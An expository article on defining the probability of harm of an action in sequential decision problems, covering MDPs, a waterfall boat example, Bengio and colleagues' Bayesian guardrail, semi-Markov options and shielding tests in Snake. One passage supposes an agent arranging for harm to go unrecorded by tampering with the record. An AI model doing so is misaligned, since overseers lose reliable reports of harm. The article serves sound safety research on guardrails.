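# Defining the harm of an action over immediate, next-decision and long-run horizons

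## Actions, outcomes and harm in a sequence of decisions

In the study of sequential decisions, the harm of an action is the probability that a particular outcome, named in advance as unacceptable, follows once an agent has taken the action. The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a person, a company, a robot or a program. If engineers can estimate this probability, they can build a check that stops an action when the probability is too high. The definition is mostly clear for a single decision, because the agent acts once and one outcome arrives. In a sequence of decisions, "follows" is ambiguous. The bad outcome may arrive immediately, a little later while the agent is still committed to what it began, or much later and only through choices the agent has not yet made.

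Some actions are hard to classify because they do no damage themselves but make later damage certain. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example on a simulated shopping site. An AI agent starts with an overfull cart, must bring the total under $50 before checkout, and has time to remove at most five items. From one starting cart, the agent could meet the budget only by using all five removals on large items. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, removed other items, left larger ones in the cart and reached checkout over budget. Each removal lowered the bill, so an observer who scored the removals one at a time would find nothing wrong, even though the first removal of a small item had already made the budget impossible to meet.

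Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call an action a "fault" if it may leave the agent with no sure way to avoid failure when it had one before. In the testing method they build on, testers take a run that ended in failure and check, state by state, whether a safe course still existed. The fault that needs repair can occur many steps before the failure.

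### A boat above a waterfall

One small example is enough to distinguish the measures of harm. A boat is beside a pier upstream of a waterfall, and its pilot can choose from four actions.

- (A) Push off hard. The boat has a 0.05 chance of wrecking on the pier in the first minute. Otherwise it is safe for ever.
- (B) Set the autopilot for three minutes. The first minute carries no risk. In each of the next two minutes the boat has a 0.1 chance of striking a rock, and if it comes through both it arrives at the slow bank.
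- (C) Drift into the fast channel. Nothing happens in the first minute, but whatever the pilot does after that, the boat goes over the falls.
- (D) Drift along the slow bank. Nothing happens in the first minute, and the pilot may then moor safely or steer into the fast channel.

The second 0.1 in (B) applies to a boat that has survived the first. The slow bank at the end of (B) is the same place as the slow bank in (D), with the same two choices. Once the pilot has set the autopilot, nobody can take the wheel back until the three minutes are up.

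### States, actions and policies

The usual model for a problem like the pilot's is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its theory grew out of 1940s and 1950s work on inventories, statistics and games. As Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, a decision brings an immediate gain or loss and also changes what happens later, so the choice with the largest immediate gain may be a poor one in the long run. The same reasoning applies directly to harm.

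A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions and transition probabilities. A state describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Each state has a set of available actions, and for each state and action, the transition probabilities give the chance of every possible next state. Most users of MDPs add a reward, a number that the agent tries to make large over time, but the measures of harm don't use one.

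In symbols, S is the set of states, A(s) is the set of actions available in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For each s and a, these probabilities sum to one. The 0.05 in (A) is P(wrecked | above the falls, push off hard).

The word "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a requirement on whoever writes the model. A boat in the fast channel goes over the falls however it got there, so its position is enough. For a boat on autopilot, the state must also record how many minutes the autopilot has run.

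The same chapter has an example with a similar structure to the pilot's problem. A robot collects empty cans and runs on a battery whose charge is either high or low. Searching for cans on a high charge never runs the battery flat, but it may bring the charge down to low. Searching on a low charge may run the battery flat, and then somebody has to rescue the robot. On a low charge, the robot can also wait for cans to come to it, or go home and recharge. So a search on a high charge does no immediate harm, and its later consequences depend on what the robot does next.

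A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. We write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. "At the slow bank, always moor" is part of a policy, and so is "at the slow bank, toss a coin to decide". Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, also allow policies that depend on the whole history of states and actions, but for the boat the current state is enough.

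A policy and a starting state together fix the probability of every possible course of events:

Pr(a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …) = π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The P factors describe the world and the π factors describe the agent. Asking about one particular action fixes a₀, which removes the first π factor but leaves the rest. Unless the agent has no real choice left, we can't compute the probability of anything beyond its next choice without assuming something about how it will choose. This is much of why harm is hard to define.

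### The harm event

Write F for the set of bad states. The harm event, H, occurs when the course of events enters F:

H = "s_t is in F for some t ≥ 1"

For the boat, F contains a single state, "wrecked", which covers the pier, the rock and the falls. The probability of harm when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π is Pr^π(H | s, a). To limit the horizon, let H_n be the event that the system enters F within n time steps. Each H_n is part of H_{n+1}, so a longer horizon can never lower the probability of harm as long as the policy stays the same.

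This formulation treats harm as binary, so a scraped hull counts either as a wreck or as no harm. Pandya and colleagues also keep a graded quantity, the distance to the edge of the failure set, which for the shopping cart is the budget minus the total. Only its sign determines whether the agent has failed. They define failure by outcomes in the world, such as a bank balance below the monthly cost of living, rather than by the wording of the agent's output. This matters because, as *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out, a series of individually permitted actions can add up to an unacceptable state.

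Harm is also permanent here, so a process that enters F never leaves it. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* follows the same convention and still classes a run as unsafe if somebody later repairs the damage. Treating harm as reversible is reasonable for other purposes. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) starts from a state in which harm has already happened and looks for the best way back to a safe one. Sutton and Barto's robot gets its battery recharged after a rescue, so a flat battery is a penalty to weigh against the cans it collects, not a harm event as defined here. Assuming permanence is less restrictive than it seems, because where the world does recover, the modeller can add a marker to the state that switches on at the first harm and never switches off.

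None of this determines what belongs in F. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) deliberately leaves that open, requiring only that harm be an event that either occurs or doesn't. In the paper's experiment, the event is an explosion, which happens whenever a kind of slot machine pays out more than a set amount. What should count as harmful is a separate moral question, and careful thinkers disagree about it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives a standard example: many rule-based theories hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, while utilitarians often see no difference. The paper also notes that philosophers working on moral uncertainty usually rank whole possible worlds, whereas an agent takes small actions whose effects unfold over a long time. So even people who agreed on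 F could disagree about how much harm to attribute to a single action.

### Time steps and decision points

In the simplest MDPs, the agent chooses at every time step. Puterman and Chan build their model around "decision epochs", the moments when the decision maker observes the state and chooses an action, and a period runs from one epoch to the next. In their example, a retailer's software checks the stock each midnight and decides what to order. The transition probability describes only the net change from one midnight to the next, not the events in between. The net change is enough to show whether permanent harm occurred, because a boat wrecked at noon is still wrecked at midnight, but it doesn't show when the harm occurred.

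Keeping track of timing requires both time steps and decision points. A time step is the smallest unit of time in the model, which is one minute for the boat. A decision point is a moment when the agent can choose again, and several time steps may pass between two decision points. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) combines the two by defining an "option" as a course of action with three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy that runs while it lasts, and a condition for ending it. Opening a door is one of the paper's examples. The agent follows an option until it ends and then chooses again, while the world continues to change at each time step.

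The autopilot is an option that ends when its time is up, which is slightly awkward to model because the ending rule depends on how long the option has run. Sutton and colleagues handle such cases by letting an option depend on everything that has happened since it began. For the boat, it is simpler to include the elapsed time in the state. This adds two states in which the pilot has nothing to decide, and the whole example then fits in a small table.

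| State | Action | State one minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Above the falls | (A) Push off hard | Wrecked 0.05, safe 0.95 |
| Above the falls | (B) Set the autopilot | Autopilot, one minute gone |
| Above the falls | (C) Drift into the fast channel | Fast channel |
| Above the falls | (D) Drift along the slow bank | Slow bank |
| Autopilot, one minute gone | No choice | Wrecked 0.1, autopilot with two minutes gone 0.9 |
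| Autopilot, two minutes gone | No choice | Wrecked 0.1, slow bank 0.9 |
| Slow bank | Moor | Safe |
| Slow bank | Steer into the fast channel | Fast channel |
| Fast channel | Anything | Wrecked |
| Safe | Anything | Safe |
| Wrecked | Anything | Wrecked |

For convenience, the table puts the trip over the falls in the minute after the boat enters the fast channel. The assumption that the autopilot is locked matters more. If the pilot could take the wheel back after one minute, the next decision point would come before the rocks instead of after them, even though the river would be the same.

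Whoever models a sequence of decisions partly chooses where the decision points lie. Language models show this, with the mismatch reversed. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pandya and colleagues treat every token as an action, but the world advances to its next state only when the model finishes its message. A single sentence of driving advice can therefore contain dozens of actions within one step of physical time.

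### What a measure of harm has to settle

To measure the harm of the pilot's four actions, we still have to decide how far ahead to look. We could count harm for the first minute, until the next decision point, or indefinitely. The general theory does not specify a horizon. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, let the probability of harm be any function of the state, the action, the data and a theory of how the world works, so their results apply whichever horizon we choose.

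A count that runs past the next decision point also needs an assumption about the pilot's later choices. After (D) the pilot can moor or steer into the fast channel, and the table gives no probability for either. One could fill in these missing π factors by assuming that the pilot will do the safest thing available, by assuming the most dangerous, or by trying to find out what this pilot usually does at the slow bank.

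Definitions of harm also differ in what they compare the action with. A bare probability of harm involves no comparison, which can mislead when the agent is already in trouble. Pandya and colleagues mention an AI system that causes a crash by refusing to steer a car as it speeds towards an obstacle. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action, which in its investment example is leaving a client's money as it is. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the action with another at the same time step, and counts a person as harmed when the action that is better on average leaves that person worse off than the alternative would have. The pilot has no obvious default, because all four actions move the boat. Somebody would have to decide which of them, or what fifth action, counts as leaving things alone.

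## Harm in the immediate outcome

The shortest horizon ends one time step after the action. The immediate harm of an action is the probability that the harm event occurs within that step, which is the probability of H₁ in the notation above:

Immediate harm of a in s = Pr(H₁ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. The first factor is the transition probability, and the second, h(s′), is the probability that the state is harmful. If the modeller has a definite set F of bad states, h is 1 inside F and 0 outside it, and the sum is the probability of landing in F. Values in between are useful when the description of a state doesn't specify whether harm has occurred. If the boat could end up "aground", and one grounding in five broke the hull, h(aground) would be 0.2.

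The formula contains no π, because the horizon ends before any later choice can matter.

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the value of an action as a sum over future times, where each further step into the future multiplies the weight by a discount factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives all times equal weight, while immediate harm uses a factor of 0, which leaves only the immediate consequences. Consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, normally counts all the consequences of an action, so a consequentialist would need a special reason to count only the immediate ones.

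For the boat, we only need to know where each action leads in the first minute.

| Action | Calculation | Immediate harm |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Push off hard | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 | 0.05 |
| (B) Set the autopilot | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| (C) Drift into the fast channel | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| (D) Drift along the slow bank | 1 × 0 | 0 |

Pushing off hard (A) has the highest immediate harm, and the other three actions tie for the lowest. A check that blocked every action with an immediate harm above 0.01 would stop (A), which carries no further risk once the boat is clear of the pier, and allow (C), which takes the boat over the falls a minute later.

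### When one step is enough

Looking one step ahead ranks actions correctly when an action affects the next state only by changing the chance of harm. If no harm occurs, the next state must have the same probabilities whatever the agent did. The condition is limited to that case because "wrecked" is itself a state, so changing the chance of harm also changes the probabilities of the next state.

Let i(a) be the immediate harm of action a, and let q be the probability that harm occurs at some later time, given that the first step passed without it. In general q depends on a. Under the condition it doesn't, as long as the agent also follows the same policy afterwards whichever action it took. Harm occurs in the long run if it occurs at once, or if it doesn't occur at once but does later:

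Long-run harm of a = i(a) + (1 − i(a)) × q = q + (1 − q) × i(a)

If q is below 1, long-run harm rises with immediate harm, i(a), so ranking actions by either gives the same order. If q is 1, long-run harm is certain for every action, so they all tie.

The actions rank in the same order by immediate and long-run harm, but the amounts differ. With q = 0.3, immediate harms of 0.05 and 0.01 become long-run harms of 0.335 and 0.307. A limit on immediate harm can therefore identify the safer action without keeping total harm low, because small risks add up over repeated choices.

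The boat example violates the condition. q is 0 after (A) and 1 after (C), so their long-run harms are 0.05 and 1, which reverses their order in the table. After (D), q is undefined until we specify how the pilot will choose at the slow bank.

The standard problems that meet the condition are bandits, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player chooses among several levers with unknown payouts, and pulling a lever doesn't alter the machine. In a contextual bandit, the player also gets information before each pull that affects which lever is best. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a contextual bandit as an MDP with a horizon of one decision. Its causal diagram of a contextual bandit lacks the arrow from each action to the next state that appears in its diagram of an ordinary MDP.

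The same simplification has long been standard for rewards. *Reinforcement Learning*, the survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, explains under the heading *Immediate Reward* that when actions don't influence state transitions, the agent only has to maximise its immediate reward given the current state. The argument above applies the same reasoning to permanent harm, with an extra factor of 1 − q because the harm can only happen once.

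A later overview that shares the survey's main title, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives online advertising as an example. The state is the web page a user is looking at, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the advertisement doesn't affect which page comes up next. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), such problems are so common that most applications aren't called bandit problems, because their builders take the bandit assumption for granted.

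That assumption can fail without anyone noticing. A doctor who sees a stream of new patients once each faces something close to a bandit problem, because treating one patient doesn't determine who comes next. If the same patient comes back, the first treatment has helped produce the state the doctor now sees. Gazi and colleagues discuss phone apps that send people health prompts and warn that poor delivery can lead someone to remove the app. A single unwelcome prompt has no measurable effect in the next minute, but it can end all the help the person would have received later.

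Exact independence is probably rare outside slot machines, but often we don't need it. Card and Smith give the example of a small personal loan to a relative. The loan could in principle have enormous long-term consequences (the relative might start an important business), but the immediate ones will probably dominate the decision. In the formula, q may differ between actions as long as the differences are small compared with the differences in immediate harm.

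### A ceiling on harm when the true model is unknown

So far the transition probabilities have come from a table. A real pilot would have to estimate them, and the estimate of immediate harm would depend on how accurate the pilot's model is. In a paper on the Bayesian oracle at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio and colleagues ask whether we can find an upper bound on the probability of harm when we don't know which model is true. The bound would be used in a shield, which they call a guardrail, to block a proposed action when its estimated harm is too high.

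To show how their framework applies to an MDP, they compute the harm probability this way:

P(H = 1 | s, a, τ, D) = Σ P_τ(s′, r | s, a) × P_harm(H = 1 | s′)

This is also immediate harm, with P_harm as the factor h. The sum also runs over the reward r, but this doesn't change the result because P_harm depends only on the next state. The formula adds τ, a theory of how the world works, which supplies the transition probabilities. D is the record so far of states, actions, next states and rewards.

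Before seeing any data, the system gives each theory a prior probability. It then multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that theory and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm, weighted by posterior, can understate the harm. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the correct member expects harm and the rest don't, the average comes out low. Using only the most worried member's estimate would be safe, but that member's theory may hardly fit the evidence. The method therefore uses the estimate of the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

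A parameter α, between 0 and 1, determines which theories count as plausible. When the theories are ranked from highest posterior to lowest, a theory is in the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The top theory always qualifies, and a smaller α admits more of the others.

Suppose the pilot has three theories about the current beside the pier:

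| Theory | Posterior | Chance that (A) wrecks the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle current | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Moderate current | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Violent current | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The true current is the moderate one. With α = 0.5, only the gentle current is plausible, and the estimate of 0.01 is too low. With α = 0.2, the moderate current is also plausible, and the highest estimate in the set is 0.05, which is correct. With α = 0.05, all three currents are plausible, and the estimate rises to 0.4.

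The main result, Proposition 4.5, gives an upper limit on α. Let δ be the chance of failure we are willing to accept over the whole run, and let P(τ*) be the prior probability of the true theory τ*. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the plausible set, for any action at any time.

The proof has three steps.

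1. If the true theory generates the data, the quantity 1 / P(τ* | D) does not rise on average as data arrive. Evidence can mislead for a while, but we can't expect it to.
2. A quantity that is never negative and doesn't rise on average is unlikely ever to become many times its starting value. Ville's inequality puts the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times that value at no more than δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × P(τ*). The paper compares this to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding: the price can't have more than a δ chance of multiplying by 1/δ, or buying it would pay.
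3. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the plausible set, because the combined posterior in the definition never exceeds one. The true theory is therefore in the set throughout, and the highest estimate is at least as high as its own.

The theorem requires the theories to form a list, possibly an infinite one, that includes the true theory with a prior above zero. The system must compute the posteriors exactly. Whoever sets α also needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior, without knowing which theory is true. The observations don't have to be independent of one another, which matters because in most sequences of decisions they aren't.

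The guarantee can lead to a large overestimate. If the moderate current had a prior of 0.3 and the pilot wants 90 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.03. With α that low, the violent current stays in the set, and the estimate for (A) is eight times the true value.

The same paper has a simpler result for observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as they are in a contextual bandit when the policy never changes. With enough data, it is safe to rely on the single theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

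The plausible set also helps with the factor h. Harm can go unrecorded, and an agent might even arrange for that to happen. Suppose two theories differ only in that one predicts actual harm and the other predicts recorded harm. While the recording works, the data can't favour either, so both are very likely to remain in the set if α is small enough. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

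### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a bandit with 10 arms, or levers. Each arm has ten visible features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and updates these probabilities after every pull. It chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards.

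To imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety, the experimenters set the reward that triggers an explosion at roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore also the most likely to explode. Each of the four guardrails rejects an arm when the arm's estimated chance of explosion is above a threshold. An episode ends after an explosion, after 25 steps, or when the guardrail rejects every arm.

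| Guardrail | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory, which a real agent would not know |
| Posterior predictive | The average over all theories, weighted by posterior |
| Plausible set | The most pessimistic theory in the plausible set |
| Single cautious theory | The theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm |

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail had almost no deaths (explosions) when the threshold was low enough. At a threshold of 0.1 it had many, even though every estimate it used was correct, because an agent that may take a risk of up to 0.1 on each of 25 pulls will often set off an explosion. The posterior predictive guardrail had no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

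The results for the plausible set depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 the agent began to die so early that it lost the chance to earn rewards. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low, even at the higher thresholds. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The single cautious theory behaved like the plausible set with a low α. Its theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since the agent's policy changes as it learns and the observations are not independent.

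Pessimism therefore had no clear advantage over plain averaging in this experiment, except that it could achieve safety through inactivity. The theorem also covers only a small part of the range of α. It guarantees a high enough estimate with probability at least 1 − α / P(τ*), and with 1,024 equally likely lists this bound reaches zero when α is about 0.001. At larger values of α, the estimates in a separate run with random choices and no guardrail were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true explosion chance of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The estimates did well overall because of the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

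The exploding bandit also doesn't quite meet the condition for one-step ranking. Pulling an arm leaves the machine unchanged but alters the agent's beliefs, and so which arms it pulls later. Two arms with the same immediate harm can therefore differ in long-run harm, because the agent learns more from one of them about where the danger is.

### Too many theories, or too few

The experiment supports the objection that pessimism blocks harmless actions. More data may not fix this, because Bengio and colleagues accept that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm where there is none. Blocking an action can also prevent evidence against such a theory from being collected. If the pilot's guardrail forbids (A) because a theory predicts a violent current, the pilot never pushes off and never makes the observation that would count against that theory.

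They tentatively suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from earlier work by Cohen and Hutter. The guardrail prevents the pilot from collecting evidence that pushing off is safe, but a mentor who pushed off safely a hundred times would supply it. It is still unclear whether this would limit what is lost through caution in general. The post that announced the paper, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, lists "moderate overcautiousness" first among the unsolved problems.

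A guardrail with a fixed threshold can be overcautious even without bad theories, because in a dangerous situation every option may have a high probability of harm and the guardrail will then reject them all. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid this with a guardrail that measures how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, raises the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm). The guardrail blocks the answer only if the rise reaches a threshold. They set a separate limit for the whole run of answers. The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say this assumption needs separate analysis where silence is itself risky.

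*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier post by Bengio, proposed rejecting any action that a plausible theory predicts to be seriously harmful. Bengio considers overcaution the lesser error because including a wrong theory can only make the system more careful, whereas if a theory is missing from those it considers, the system may predict with high confidence that a harmful action is safe.

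*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the theorem guarantees nothing if the true theory is not on the list. To check that it is on the list, we would have to verify that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what we wanted the guarantee for.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how the guardrail can underestimate risk. A coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior probability of each theory comes close to 1 and then close to 0, infinitely often. Suppose that heads means harm, and that the theories give heads a probability of 0.6 and 0.4. Whenever the posterior of the theory that favours heads has dropped below α, the guardrail puts the risk at 0.4 when it is really 0.5.

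Bengio's partial reply is to include in the list every theory in the human record that fits the data, so that the system could miss only what people have also missed. That would be a real improvement on a single model, but it would not meet the theorem's condition. It also assumes a machine that can compute the posteriors. One of the paper's co-authors, introducing *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) on an online forum, agreed that building such a machine is the hard part.

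### A one-step event and a bound for any event

The bound doesn't require the harm to be a one-step event like the explosion. The proof shows that the true theory stays in the plausible set, so the set's highest estimate of an event's probability is at least as high as the true probability, provided every theory gives the event a probability. The event could be "the boat wrecks in the first minute" or "the boat ever wrecks", but for the second, each theory must also predict how the pilot will act later.

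For the boat, the choice of event matters more than uncertainty about the river. If the cheating guardrail has the true transition table and checks for a wreck in the first minute, it blocks (A) at any threshold below 0.05 but allows (C) at every threshold, because the immediate harm of (C) is 0. More data would not help, since the estimate is already correct. Blocking (C) requires a different event, either one that covers a longer period or one that counts entering the fast channel as harm.

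## Harm before the next decision

A pilot who sets the autopilot commits the boat for three minutes, and immediate harm counts only the first of them. A longer horizon runs until the pilot can choose again. If N is the number of time steps until that decision point, the next-decision harm of an action is the probability that the harm event occurs within those N steps:

Next-decision harm of a in s = Pr(H_N | s, a) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

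Here p₁ is the chance of harm in the first step, p₂ is the chance of harm in the second step if the first caused no harm, and so on. Each factor is the chance of no harm in one step, so the product is the chance of no harm in any of them.

| Action | Minutes until the next choice | Chance of surviving them | Immediate harm | Next-decision harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Push off hard | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
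| (B) Set the autopilot | 3 | 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |
| (C) Drift into the fast channel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (D) Drift along the slow bank | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two risks in (B) would give 0.2, which is slightly too high because only nine boats in ten reach the second rock. The other three actions last one minute, so the longer horizon doesn't change their harm. (B) tied for safest on immediate harm but now ranks last, behind (A).

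### Actions of uncertain length

The formula treats N as known, but an action may last for a random time. Suppose the autopilot has an even chance of switching itself off after the second minute, at a place where the pilot can take over. The boat is equally likely to face one risk of 0.1 or both risks, so the next-decision harm is the average of 0.1 and 0.19, or 0.145.

Using the average length instead can give a badly wrong answer. At a steady risk of 0.1 a minute, an action equally likely to last 1 minute or 21 has a next-decision harm of about 0.50, while an action that always lasts 11 minutes, the same average, has a next-decision harm of about 0.69. The later minutes of a long action add little harm because most boats have wrecked by then.

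The length may also depend on the danger, as it would if the autopilot handed back control on detecting a rock. We then have to work state by state. Let u(s) be the probability of harm before the action ends, given that it is still running in state s, and let β(s′) be the probability that it ends on arrival in s′. If a is the move that the autopilot makes in s, then

u(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × c(s′)

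where c(s′) is 1 if s′ is in F and (1 − β(s′)) × u(s′) otherwise. For the original autopilot, u is 0.1 when two minutes have gone and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 when one has gone, which agrees with the table.

### Commitments in the theory of decisions

Operations researchers worked out how to plan with commitments like these in the early 1960s. Jewell (1962), in *Markov-Renewal Programming*, extended the Markov decision process by making the time between one state and the next random. The decision maker chooses on entering a state, and that choice affects both the next state and the time taken to reach it. The next choice comes only on arrival. Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, notes that Jewell and two others had independently found some of the same results. Howard also explains that the process is called a "semi-Markov decision process" because it has the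 Markov property only at the moments of transition.

Jewell distinguishes a horizon with a fixed number of transitions from one with a fixed length of time, and warns that the best policies for the two may not resemble each other. Next-decision harm uses a horizon of one transition, however long that takes, because a fixed-time horizon can end in the middle of an action.

In this older theory, an extended action was a single unit with a start and an end, and the steps between them were not modeled. The options of Sutton and colleagues, described earlier, let us examine those steps. Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with any fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. For permanent harm, treating the extended action as a single unit would be enough to give the total of 0.19, but we need the individual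 steps to see when the risk arises and what stopping earlier would change.

Next-decision harm counts what happens before the agent can choose again, whether or not the controls change in the meantime. An option follows a policy, so an autopilot running one could steer around a rock it detects. By contrast, *Increasing Information for Model Predictive Control with Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2025) holds the control signal constant between decisions. The risks may differ between the two cases.

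The interval is important because no later choice can prevent harm within it. Sutton and colleagues write the value of an option as the reward collected while it runs plus the value of the state in which it ends. The same split works for harm. If the agent follows policy π from the next decision point onwards, then

Total harm of a under π = next-decision harm + Σ Pr(unharmed in s′ at the next decision point) × (harm from s′ under π)

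The policy π appears only in the second term. For the autopilot, total harm is 0.19 + 0.81 × (harm from the slow bank). Good steering at the slow bank can reduce the second term to zero, but it doesn't change the 0.19.

If an agent can interrupt an option, the interval before its next decision is shorter. Sutton and colleagues describe an agent that compares, at every step, the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is better. They prove that this never does worse than running every option to its end. In one of their navigation tasks, where each option leads to a landmark, the best route without interruption took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent could cut corners and finish in 474 steps, while the best possible route took 425. The theorem also applies to harm if we define value as the chance of avoiding it.

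### Checking the next choice while the current action runs

A robot travelling along a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) use this time to check the actions that will be available there.

The model is a map of locations joined by edges. The controlled agent, called the avatar, shares the map with other agents, called adversaries, whose choices follow known probabilities. A task is a series of moves along the edges, such as walking the length of a corridor, and always ends at a location where the avatar can choose another task. The avatar is in a decision state when it is its turn and it has no moves left in its current task.

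Suppose the avatar has just committed to a corridor six moves long. The method then works as follows.

1. The program starts computing as soon as the avatar sets off. It builds a model of the near future that covers the six turns in the corridor and a further h turns after the junction.
2. During the first six turns only the adversaries make choices. The avatar will reach a known junction, but the adversaries could be in many different places when it does, so the program considers every decision state that could result.
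3. For each task available at the junction, the program computes the smallest possible probability of a violation, such as a collision, over all 6 + h turns. This assumes that the avatar takes that task at the junction and the safest available task at every later one.
4. The shield compares the tasks and blocks those that are too risky relative to the safest.
5. If an adversary makes a choice while the avatar is still in the corridor, the program can recompute from the state it now observes, if there is time.

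One can find the values in step 3 by working backwards from the end of the horizon, where the remaining risk is zero. An unsafe state has the value 1. Where an adversary chooses, the value is the average over its choices, weighted by their probabilities. Where the avatar chooses, it is the smallest value among its choices. This calculation includes harm beyond the next decision state, so the result is a version of least future harm cut off after h turns. Könighofer and colleagues point out that assuming the most dangerous later choices instead would give a stricter shield.

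The comparison in step 4 uses a number δ between 0 and 1. A task passes if δ times its risk is no greater than the smallest risk available. With δ = 0.5, for example, a task may carry up to twice the smallest risk. The safest task always passes, so the avatar always has a move. But if one task carries no risk, the rule blocks every task that carries any risk, however small. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a fixed limit on risk, with the safest task as a fallback when no task meets the limit.

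Step 3 includes harm in the corridor the avatar is already in, which no choice at the junction can affect. Suppose this harm has a probability of 0.1, and two tasks at the junction would add risks of 0.01 and 0.05 for an avatar that gets there. The tasks' values are 0.109 and 0.145, so both pass with δ = 0.7. If harm were measured from the junction, the second task would be five times as risky as the first and would fail. Recomputing along the way, as in step 5, helps because it drops risks that have already passed.

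The results must be ready by the time the avatar reaches the junction, but the method has no guaranteed maximum computing time. Könighofer and colleagues therefore restrict it to settings where the agent can do something else in the meantime, such as wait, which may not be possible for a boat drifting towards a waterfall.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) compute the best chance of staying safe over h steps, counting the action itself as the first. They keep h finite because the probability of a violation over an unlimited future is often one, and errors in the model can add up. But they recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision states, since a shorter one can miss some of the harm. In the boat example, with one-minute steps and h = 2, the autopilot would have a harm of 0.1 instead of 0.19, because the calculation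 stops while the boat is still among the rocks.

### The results in a game of Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all its own apples first or cut the other off, and the avatar chooses a direction at each crossing.

In timing tests of 200 shield computations per setting on one map, every computation up to a horizon of 17 took less than a second. At a horizon of 20, computations took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grew exponentially with the horizon. An earlier shield for a similar problem, cited for comparison, computed every case in advance and took about six hours for a horizon of 10.

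A simple learning agent trained with a shield and a horizon of 15 never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. The 96 wins don't show how well the first agent would have played without its shield. A later experiment tested this by running each trained agent for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. These agents used a neural network and received rewards for winning, including by cutting off the other snake. Some of the training shields also penalized the agent for each action they blocked.

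| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Limit of 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
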